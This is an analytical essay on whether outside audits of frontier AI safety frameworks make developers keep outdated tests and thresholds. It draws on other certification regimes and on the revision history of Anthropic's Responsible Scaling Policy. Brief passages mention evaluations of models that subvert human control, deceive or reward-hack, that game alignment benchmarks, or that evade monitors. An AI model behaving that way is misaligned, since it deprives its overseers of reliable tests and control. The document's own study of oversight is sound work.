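# Ossification of AI Safety Procedures Under Audit

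## What are AI safety frameworks, who audits them, and what would it mean for them to ossify?

An AI safety framework is an AI developer's policy on how it will test its advanced models for dangerous abilities and what protections it will add if it finds any. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and by December 2025 twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such policies and now does much of the outside checking.

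Companies wrote these policies for themselves, and outsiders have had little means of telling whether they follow them. Outside organisations are now starting to check, which should help but may also cause ossification, where a company keeps an outdated test or threshold because it would have to explain changing a procedure that has been audited. The opposite danger is that a company nobody is watching weakens its policy.

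### From a test to a safeguard

Biological weapons best illustrate how the parts of a framework fit together. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background.

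To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic tested how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on LAB-Bench, an open-source biology benchmark. None of these tests measures the threshold directly, because developers won't have undergraduates try to build a real weapon, so staff have to judge from indirect evidence. The results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Seven of the twelve frameworks dealt with elicitation.

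If the company concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, it has to strengthen its safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Others restrict what users can get the released model to do. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release when safeguards fall short, and eight set conditions for halting development.

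Some thresholds are easier for an outsider to check than others. xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores, while Microsoft chose qualitative levels, saying they leave flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still developing. An auditor can quickly compare a score with a threshold, but deciding whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert takes expertise and probably debate. All twelve companies included some provision for updating their policies, so none intended its framework to be permanent. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements.

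### Checking compliance and checking adequacy

An outside review can assess compliance or adequacy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) defines a compliance review as an independent check of whether a company follows its own framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to deal with the risks.

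Suppose a company has promised to run a particular biology test before each release, and every recent model has scored close to the maximum. The test is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. A compliance reviewer has nothing to report if the company ran the test and recorded the score, but an adequacy reviewer should report that the test has become useless. If the company drops the test without first amending its framework, the compliance reviewer will record a breach. Ossification is therefore mainly a worry about compliance review, since competent adequacy review works against it.

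The strength of the worry depends on what the compliance reviewer measures. A framework is mostly prose, so someone has to decide what counts as complying with it. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to decide this.

The least demanding option is to grade each commitment as written, either as pass or fail, or on a scale from compliant to noncompliant. Outsiders can then match the results to the published text. But vague commitments are hard to grade. One of the paper's sample commitments is to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", and two honest reviewers could easily disagree about how much feedback is enough. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of very vague commitments may turn into box-ticking, since almost any behaviour would pass.

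Alternatively, the company can break its policy down into a control framework, a list of separate items that an auditor can mark as met or not met. In the paper's mock example, the objective is to keep a safety case (the company's structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. Five controls support this objective, including two designated staff monitors, a quarterly review of the threat model and a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random set of the controls for each objective and notes any deviations. Finance and information security already work this way, so companies can draw on plenty of existing expertise. But the paper cautions that rigid controls could make the company less flexible when new risks emerge. A company that replaced its quarterly threat-model review with continuous monitoring would fail the control if the auditor read it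 literally.

The last option is a process maturity framework, which grades how well the company runs each process on a five-level scale from "reactive" to "optimized", usually with level three as the target. The paper's example is forecasting when models will reach capability thresholds. At level one, the company does little or no forecasting. At level three, it has a fully described process, follows it consistently and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At level four, it also revises its forecasts when new information arrives, such as a model saturating a benchmark. Because companies earn credit for revision, this method is the least likely to freeze a company's procedures. However, it is expensive to set up, and companies seldom use it to assess compliance.

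The minimal version of the paper's recommendations uses the plain text, the middle version uses a light control framework, and the most thorough version uses a comprehensive one. The last two are repeated every twelve months. None of the three uses the maturity scale, so if developers take this advice, they will add rigour by adding yes-or-no items.

### Who checks what in December 2026

Very little outside checking so far has been compliance review in this sense. Homewood and colleagues report that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews by 2025, but most of what outsiders have published since is closer to adequacy review.

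The best example is METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. METR (2026) examined the section of the February 2026 report on AI automating research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small internal survey about use of the model and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report in response. This is a single case and concerns a report, not a framework, but here scrutiny seems to have prompted a revision rather than discouraged one.

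METR's next, deeper review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive non-public data and still would not make a stronger claim than "plausible", which suggests that it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

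METR's access has grown in the meantime. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. METR publishes its own findings, but Anthropic can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

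Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) comes closest to promising compliance review, since it says one purpose of embedded evaluators is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. The announcement also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

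OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the company's description of their assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of those assignments.

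| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Length and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether monitors could detect it | Six people for four months; may explain publicly what limited its work |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
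| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

As described, none of these assignments checks OpenAI's conduct against its own framework. Transluce's is the most relevant to ossification, because it will judge whether the company's tests are any good. Its access is limited, and Transluce says it is "not comparable" to an employee's. Other researchers have criticised the whole programme on similar grounds. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and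 that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The White House accord could lead to something more like a conventional audit. At the end of September, six developers signed a four-point commitment to internal controls and independent assessment. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Dates followed in early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Duball lists xAI instead of SpaceX) have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards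 for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

If ossification happens at all, one would expect it where a company has fixed internal standards, an outside auditor and a board committee that asks about compliance. Much may depend on which auditors the companies hire. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on compliance experience and low on knowledge of frontier AI, and they rate evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research the opposite way.

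All of this is very recent. METR ran its first exercise covering several developers at once this year, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the exercise as a pilot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) places the best current practice on the lowest of its four levels of assurance. It also warns that auditing might become "a checkbox exercise or lag behind changes in the industry", and proposes that audit findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions fail. In September, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Claims that audits have or have not frozen AI safety procedures currently rest mostly on evidence from other industries or on the behaviour of developers that nobody had yet audited.

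### Ossification, loosening and their look-alikes

The word ossification comes from American legal scholarship on how agencies make rules. Applied to safety frameworks, it means that a procedure persists even though its users know it is outdated, because changing it under scrutiny is too burdensome. The definition deliberately excludes outdated procedures that persist for other reasons. If the company is still running the saturated biology test two years later, an outsider can see that the test is old but not whether auditors are the reason it was kept.

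The simplest explanation is neglect. Perhaps nobody noticed that the scores had become meaningless, or nobody was responsible for checking. Audits ought to help, since a scheduled review requires somebody to reread the document.

Or the staff may know that the test is poor but have nothing better. This is normal for some risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the existing alignment benchmarks. Cotra worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is. If so, a weak test for this kind of risk would stay in use with or without an auditor, and making revisions easier would not help much.

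Deliberate caution is harder to recognise. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline looks outdated because novices now have better tools, but it makes the threshold stricter, since nearly all the help a new model gives counts towards it. With a 2026 baseline, when capable chatbots are everywhere, the same model would add much less and might never reach "High". A company could therefore keep the 2021 baseline out of caution.

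Changing the date would instead be an example of loosening, which is a revision that lowers the protection a developer has promised, whatever the stated reason. The staff who proposed the new baseline might sincerely regard it as housekeeping, but it would still let more dangerous models through without extra safeguards. Deleting a commitment is not always loosening. A company that replaces the saturated biology test with a harder one removes a commitment but raises the level of protection.

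A convincing case of ossification therefore needs evidence that staff knew the procedure was outdated, that they had a replacement that would not have lowered protection, and that the burden of changing it under scrutiny stopped them. Evidence for the last point is the hardest to get, because a company that considers a revision and drops it has no new version to publish. That evidence would have to come from staff or auditors.

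## Why does verification make a procedure costly to change?

When a developer drops a revision because of the burden, that burden usually has several parts. In the earlier example of the saturated biology test, suppose the developer and its auditor have agreed on a control that requires staff to run the test, record the score and send it to the head of safety before each release. The evaluations team knows that the scores no longer mean anything, and one of its members has built a harder test. Without an auditor, the team could start using the new test next week and update the documents afterwards.

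### What a revision costs

To change a test that an auditor checks, the company has to amend its framework, rewrite the control and change the records it keeps. The auditor then has to start again on that item, checking both that the new test suits its purpose and that staff run it. Evidence that staff run it builds up slowly, since a company with four releases a year produces only four records a year.

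The cost of this rework in AI is unknown, but other fields suggest a range. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), a paper on cybersecurity for cars, repeats a figure from avionics, where changing a single line of code can cost on the order of millions of dollars. That figure is second-hand and presumably near the top of the range. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) draws on 18 interviews and 13 papers about Common Criteria, a standard for security products, and DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. It found that small changes were fairly cheap, because evaluators reused as much of the old evidence as they could and did not re-examine unchanged parts. A major change required complete recertification, and an average Common Criteria evaluation took about a year. People in both fields complained about cost and delay, but the aircraft developers minded the delay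 less because their products take years to develop anyway. AI developers, who release new models every few months, are more like the security vendors.

Both standards certify products, whereas a safety framework is a set of procedures, so the sums don't apply to it, though the pattern probably does. Swapping one biology test for another should leave the evidence for most other controls intact, but a new way of defining capability thresholds could make nearly all of it useless.

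When a verified procedure changes, somebody has to justify the change to management, the auditor and perhaps a board committee. Homewood and colleagues note that reviews take up senior managers' time, that lawyers may have to oversee what the reviewer sees, and that fees rise with the hours worked. Justifying a change takes more work when the auditor doesn't know the new method. Aircraft software developers who wanted to replace some testing with models and simulation often had to teach the evaluators about these techniques before convincing them that the software still met the safety requirements. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, this limited how widely developers used the techniques. This precedent is discouraging for AI safety, where the better test is usually the newer one and the auditor may well have a background in accounting.

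Even a well-justified revision may look like a retreat, because improving a framework and loosening it often both start with removing a commitment from the text. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers will sometimes wrongly find a company noncompliant and expose it to unjustified negative attention. They have in mind reviews of a company's conduct, but someone comparing two versions of a framework could make the same mistake. Having to explain at length why a deleted test was worthless is unpleasant for a company, even if it is right.

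Employees also risk more blame for changing a procedure than for keeping it. If a new test misses a dangerous model, the memo proposing the switch identifies who suggested it. If the old test misses the same model, no one employee is clearly responsible, because the company followed an audited procedure that was perhaps chosen by people who have since left. The employee who proposes a change takes on much of the risk and gets little of the benefit, so proposing a revision can be bad for the employee even when the revision would be good for the company.

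Evidence for this asymmetry is thin. The nearest case comes from US financial auditing, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to attest to listed companies' internal controls. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collected feedback on the first year, and their *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2005) describes assessments that had become a "check-the-box exercise". Many commenters felt that auditors hesitated to use professional judgement, so that everyone tested too many controls. Some thought auditors worried about how their own inspectors would judge them. This feedback fits the idea that people under scrutiny do whatever is easiest to defend. But it concerns excessive testing rather than refusals to change, and SEC staff expected many first-year problems to fade with experience.

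The asymmetry can also reverse once someone has written down that a procedure is stale. Homewood and colleagues note that if a review reveals that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly, this may help establish negligence in court. Once someone has emailed a colleague that a biology test is saturated, the colleague is responsible for keeping the test. That should encourage revision, though it also gives staff a reason not to send the email.

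### A simple model

These costs fit into one inequality. A developer revises a procedure only if

B > R + J + qL

where B is the benefit of the revision to the developer, R is the cost of rework, J is the cost of justification, q is the chance that reviewers or the public read the revision as a weakening, and L is the loss to the developer if they do. Blame belongs in L, since it falls on the company or its staff when a change goes down badly.

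Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that the harder biology test is worth 10 to the company, and that the company would lose 3 to rework, 2 to justification, and 20 if it were accused of weakening the framework. If q, the probability of that misreading, is 0.3, the expected loss from misreading is 0.3 × 20 = 6. The total expected loss is then 11, so the company shelves an improvement that everyone on the team wants. If q is only 0.1, the total falls to 7 and the improvement goes ahead. The break-even value of q is (10 − 3 − 2) / 20, or 0.25.

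Now suppose the company wants to drop the test without replacing it, and reviewers would recognise this as a weakening nine times out of ten. The cost is 3 + 2 + 18 = 23, and the company keeps the test. The friction that was a nuisance earlier is useful here. If reviewers can tell the two revisions apart, the improvement costs 7 and the weakening costs 23, so any benefit between those figures justifies the improvement but not the weakening. If they can't, and q is 0.5 for both, each revision costs 15 and scrutiny discourages them equally.

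| Revision | B | R + J | q | L | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement that reviewers often misread | 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 20 | 11 | Shelved |
| Improvement that reviewers seldom misread | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 20 | 7 | Goes ahead |
| Weakening that reviewers usually recognise | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 20 | 23 | Shelved |
| Improvement that reviewers seldom misread, with a heavier penalty | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 60 | 11 | Shelved |
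| Weakening under strong commercial pressure | 40 | 5 | 0.9 | 20 | 23 | Goes ahead |

The fourth row shows a problem with punishing loosening more harshly. Tripling L greatly raises the cost of weakening, but it also stops the improvement, even though reviewers misread it only one time in ten. Reducing the paperwork works better. If rework and justification together cost 2 instead of 5, the improvement goes ahead even at q = 0.3, at a total cost of 8, while the weakening still costs 20.

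The last row is more worrying because B includes only what the developer gains. B will tend to be small for improvements, since most of the benefit of a better test goes to the public, who are less likely to suffer an attack. It will tend to be large for the loosenings that matter most, such as dropping a test that blocks a profitable release. Loosening also takes less rework, because a replacement test needs building, documenting and a track record, while deleting a test needs almost none of this. R and J alone therefore do little to deter loosening, and nearly all of the useful deterrence comes from qL, which requires somebody competent to read the new version.

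This also makes it hard to say in general whether auditing increases friction. It surely raises R and J. Its effect on q depends on the auditor, since developers' frameworks are public and critics can misread a revision even without an auditor. A reviewer who only notices that an item is missing will raise q, but one who understands the new test and will vouch for it will lower q for a genuine improvement, and that reduction might outweigh the extra paperwork.

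B also changes over time. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that AI standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. They give the example of ChatGPT, which moved to a new underlying model and began handling images within about a year, so an audit standard suited to the original would have been useless. If they are right, a revision worth 10 in January might be worth 15 by December, enough to cover a cost of 11. Ossification would then mostly delay revisions, and the harm would depend on which models the company releases while it waits.

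Companies will probably also save up changes. Much of J is the same for a small revision as for a large one, so five improvements that aren't worth making separately may be worth making together. But a reviewer who receives forty edits at once is less likely to notice one that lowers protection.

### How an audit standard can reward standing still

Some auditing rules favour companies that leave their audited controls unchanged. *AS 2201* is the standard for auditing internal controls over financial reporting at US listed companies, set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors. Auditors need more evidence for riskier controls, and one factor in judging risk is whether the control, or the process around it, has changed since the last audit. If they judge the risk lower than in the first year, they may do less testing.

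For entirely automated controls, the auditor may go further and use what the standard calls "benchmarking". For example, the auditor might test a program that calculates a company's interest income once, to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor checks that nobody has altered the program and that the company still has effective general controls over program changes, access and computer operations. If so, the auditor may conclude, without repeating last year's specific tests, that the program still works. Applications that seldom change are better candidates for benchmarking. If the company alters the program, it loses this shortcut at least until the auditor has tested the new version.

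Replacing a control partway through the year can also complicate the audit. The new control must run long enough for the auditor to test its design and operation. If it has, the auditor can ignore the old one when giving an opinion on internal controls. But the same auditor also audits the accounts, and if they planned to rely on the old control for the months it was in use, they may have to test both controls. A finance director who wants a cheap audit therefore has some reason to delay the change until the new financial year.

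The incentive to leave controls alone has limits. The PCAOB expressly allows companies to change controls to make them more effective, and auditors are supposed to vary their testing from year to year so that companies can't predict it. Baselines also expire. The standard sets no fixed interval, but the consulting firm Protiviti says that three years is generally considered appropriate, and that benchmarking is typically off limits in high-risk areas such as revenue. The evidence shows that companies can save something on audit fees by leaving a control alone, but it doesn't prove that they have kept bad controls for that reason.

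In an AI company, benchmarking would best suit automated evaluations, which run the same questions through the same scoring code each time. Most other framework commitments depend on staff judgement and wouldn't qualify. But automated evaluations are also among the quickest to go out of date. An auditor could confirm every year that nobody had changed the biology test's code, and carry forward the finding that the test worked, long after every new model was scoring near the maximum.

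An auditor who followed all of AS 2201 would avoid that mistake, because the standard requires auditors to consider whether conditions around a control have changed when they decide when to set a new baseline. Its example is a program written on the assumption that a file will contain only positive amounts. Once negative amounts appear, the program no longer works, even though its code hasn't changed. A saturated evaluation fails in the same way, because the test has stayed the same while the models have changed. AI auditors may adopt the reduced testing for unchanged controls but forget the duty to check whether those controls still make sense.

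### Would certificates that lapse deter change?

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", which is close to the opposite of benchmarking. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the company deploys the model. It would also define a material change. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed it. Alternatively, certificates could have an expiry date. Companies would warn auditors about upcoming changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to them.

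This makes revision more expensive only if the company can keep its certificate by doing nothing. Let C be whatever a company loses while its certificate is downgraded, such as customers who insist on a valid one. If C is 4, the improvement that cost 7 then costs 11, and the company shelves it. But if the certificate also lapses when the biology test becomes saturated, the company loses C either way, and the comparison is again 10 against 7. Revising may even be the only way to get the certificate back.

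Whether live certification deters improvement therefore depends on whether a certificate lapses as reliably when a test goes stale as when something changes. It should lapse in both cases, since assurance is supposed to last only while its underlying assumptions hold, but auditors will find it much easier to detect a new model version than a test that has quietly stopped working. The proposal may still work because developers release new models so often. If each release prompts a review anyway, a company can replace the test at the same time and lose little extra. Brundage and colleagues would also keep most reviews narrow, examining slow-moving matters such as governance in depth once or twice a year and using automated monitoring for things that change daily.

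A US government programme shows the danger of a rule under which a product loses its certified status when a flaw is fixed but not when the flaw is discovered. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps run a scheme that validates cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that carries out encryption, against a standard called FIPS 140. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains what happens when a vendor fixes a security flaw. The old version keeps its validation, while the repaired version has none until a laboratory has tested it and the programme has accepted the update. This accurately reflects what has been tested, but it strongly discourages vendors from fixing flaws, at least where customers must buy validated products. NIST strongly recommends patching anyway and offers an expedited route for the paperwork.

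The programme's managers seem to have recognised that vendors had too little incentive to patch. *zen or the art of fips certificate maintenance*, by the testing laboratory atsec, describes the arrangements under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, where a new certificate lasts five years. If a patch fixes a flaw on the official public list, the laboratory reruns only the applicable tests and NIST waives its fee, explicitly to encourage vendors to patch. If more than 30% of the security-relevant part changes, the vendor needs the equivalent of a new validation.

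It is harder to say how much patching the rule has prevented. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a practitioner's blog post, counts 415 modules validated under the newer FIPS 140-3 and finds that 324, or 78%, have no recorded public update since their first validation. A commenter blames the rules, under which changing the code can mean waiting a year or more. The count alone doesn't establish this, though it may be right. The validations are recent, so some modules may not have needed a fix yet. Some vendors may have issued patches without seeking validation, and others may be negligent.

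Common Criteria softens the rule by letting vendors make minor changes without a full re-evaluation, but this creates a different problem. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of several thousand certificates, examined 25 of these maintenance updates for products in which flaws had come to light after certification. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were publicly known before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and revised the guidance so that users would keep it switched off. Several vendors argued that the flaws were outside the scope of the certification, and gave their reasons in impact analyses that are not public. The researchers found these cases the most troubling, so they are probably not typical, and the three-year delay may have had nothing to do with the rules.

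Live certification would need a similar line between material and minor changes, and Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed where to draw it. AI systems change more often than most certified products, and their behaviour can shift gradually without any single change looking important. If auditors treat every adjustment as material, certificates will be downgraded much of the time and customers will start to ignore them. But letting developers decide what is minor, and keep their reasons confidential as the security vendors did, would allow a company to swap a hard test for an easy one and keep its certificate.

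## Have AI developers kept procedures they knew to be outdated?

The inequality above used invented figures, and the evidence on patches and certificates came from other industries. The best evidence about AI developers is the history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic publishes every version with a list of changes, and in 2024 it published a list of its departures from the policy. The employee who led the latest rewrite has also publicly described what he thought was wrong with the old version.

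### Anthropic's first year under its own rules

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, required staff to test models every three months, using placeholder tasks to measure autonomy (how well a model works without human help). The board had to approve the tests in advance. When Anthropic replaced this version in October 2024, it also reviewed its own compliance and found four instances in which it had not met the letter of the requirements (Anthropic, 2026).

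Some of the listed failings came from attempts to improve the evaluations. The latest round finished three days after the three-month deadline because the teams were improving their elicitation, which Anthropic says made the evaluations better. The evaluators had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with new ones, which they thought were a stronger test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. The policy was ambiguous, but on one reading the company should have amended it before changing the tasks, so the change was listed too.

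Anthropic also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step. It thought this was unlikely to have badly understated what its models could do, and it began tracking such gaps. In one domain, staff had also not designed the tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy called for, a margin meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. They had no technique that could predict the margin with confidence, so they relied on observation and rough predictions.

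A pass-or-fail audit would have recorded four failures, although the late round and the new autonomy tasks probably improved the testing. The missing techniques made it worse, and nobody knew how to measure the buffer. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, but it was assessing its own work.

The autonomy tasks are evidence against ossification. Anthropic had a weak test and a better one, and it used the better one without waiting for a policy update. In February 2026, the company made this kind of ambiguity easier to deal with by giving staff an informal way to ask whether something might violate the policy.

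The three-month interval is closer to a real case. Anthropic says in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the interval forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. The teams kept to it anyway, to within three days in the latest round. Version 2.0 then lengthened the interval to six months' worth of improvements to a trained model, or a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms), if that came sooner. How long staff had known about the problem isn't public, but the old rule lasted only thirteen months. Some people will doubt that testing half as often is an improvement, however good the tests are.

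Version 2.0 also stopped naming tests in advance. Staff instead had to use the best tests available at the time to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to practically approve them in advance. This is unusually direct evidence that an approval rule can interfere with good testing. But Anthropic solved the problem by dropping the rule, which also removed something an auditor could have checked.

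### The rewrite that took a year

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the company's own policy, and began pushing for a major rewrite the next month. Version 3.0 came out on 24 February 2026, with Karnofsky as its lead author.

Karnofsky had always thought of Anthropic's original policy as a first draft, but he says people treated it as a "sacred cow", and many saw any revision that bound the company less tightly as inherently dishonourable. If he had expected this, he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy at the start. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but he found this revision too hard. He rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, and wishes the change had come a lot faster, because the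 old policy was distorting safety work every day.

One of Karnofsky's examples is information security. Anthropic's policy called for a stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, once models became capable enough. To meet the security requirements, Anthropic concentrated on preventing theft of model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protection against sophisticated employees who already had access to the weights, which he regards as unrealistic in the time available.

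The safeguards for still more capable models caused more trouble. People generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability that this requirement would apply within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet it without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could work on projects that were unlikely to succeed, or they could make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

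This affected how people judged the models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these higher thresholds, its policy would require it to pause or slow down. That would greatly harm the company and, in Karnofsky's view, bring little public benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

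That pressure is a different problem from ossification, but it can grow out of it. If a threshold is too hard to change, people may start to bend their judgement of whether a model has reached it, while the text stays the same. Anthropic has been cautious in two cases where caution did not require a pause, which is at least consistent with this. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 without firm evidence that the risk was high, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, much like the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. Karnofsky's complaint is about thresholds where caution would have meant a pause. A compliance reviewer who checked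 only that staff had followed the decision procedure would probably not notice if they had been less cautious at those thresholds.

### How far to trust this account

Karnofsky had spent a year arguing that the old policy was harmful, so his criticism of it is unsurprising. His account also suits his employer, because version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready (described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*), and critics saw this as a broken commitment. His testimony still deserves some weight, because he helped create the approach he criticises, and a company would not normally advertise that its staff felt pressure to find its models safe.

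This is only one person's testimony, though, and the company's announcement of the rewrite doesn't mention any friction in revising the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons: thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone. It gave biology tests as an example of the ambiguity. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't use them to argue that risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that risk is high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. This looks more like a lack of better tests than ossification.

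The year of delay is also hard to interpret, because part of it must have gone to ordinary work. Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for better safeguards, and the Risk Reports, parts of which METR has since reviewed. For each Roadmap goal, Anthropic had to find out who needed to be involved and whether they thought it was feasible. Any large organisation would need months for this, even without outside scrutiny.

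Anthropic had also kept revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.1, issued in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. Version 2.2, issued in May, changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated that standard the same month. The company can evidently make a change as small as a footnote quickly when it needs to, although a new structure takes it a year.

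This is a partial case of ossification. At least one senior person believed the policy was outdated, and he says that people's attitudes to revision made it much harder to change. But the replacement dropped the promise to pause, so it is disputed whether it protects the public as well as the old policy did. If it doesn't, the difficulty of changing the old policy served its purpose by delaying a weaker one.

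### How quickly Anthropic revises now

Anthropic followed its rewrite with four more versions in less than five months.

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Longer testing interval; tests no longer named in advance |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
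| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More oversight of external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold revised again; changes to Risk Reports |

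Revisions through version 3.0 came about seven months apart on average. The next four came about five weeks apart, even though the policy requires the board to approve every change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. This pace does not look like general paralysis.

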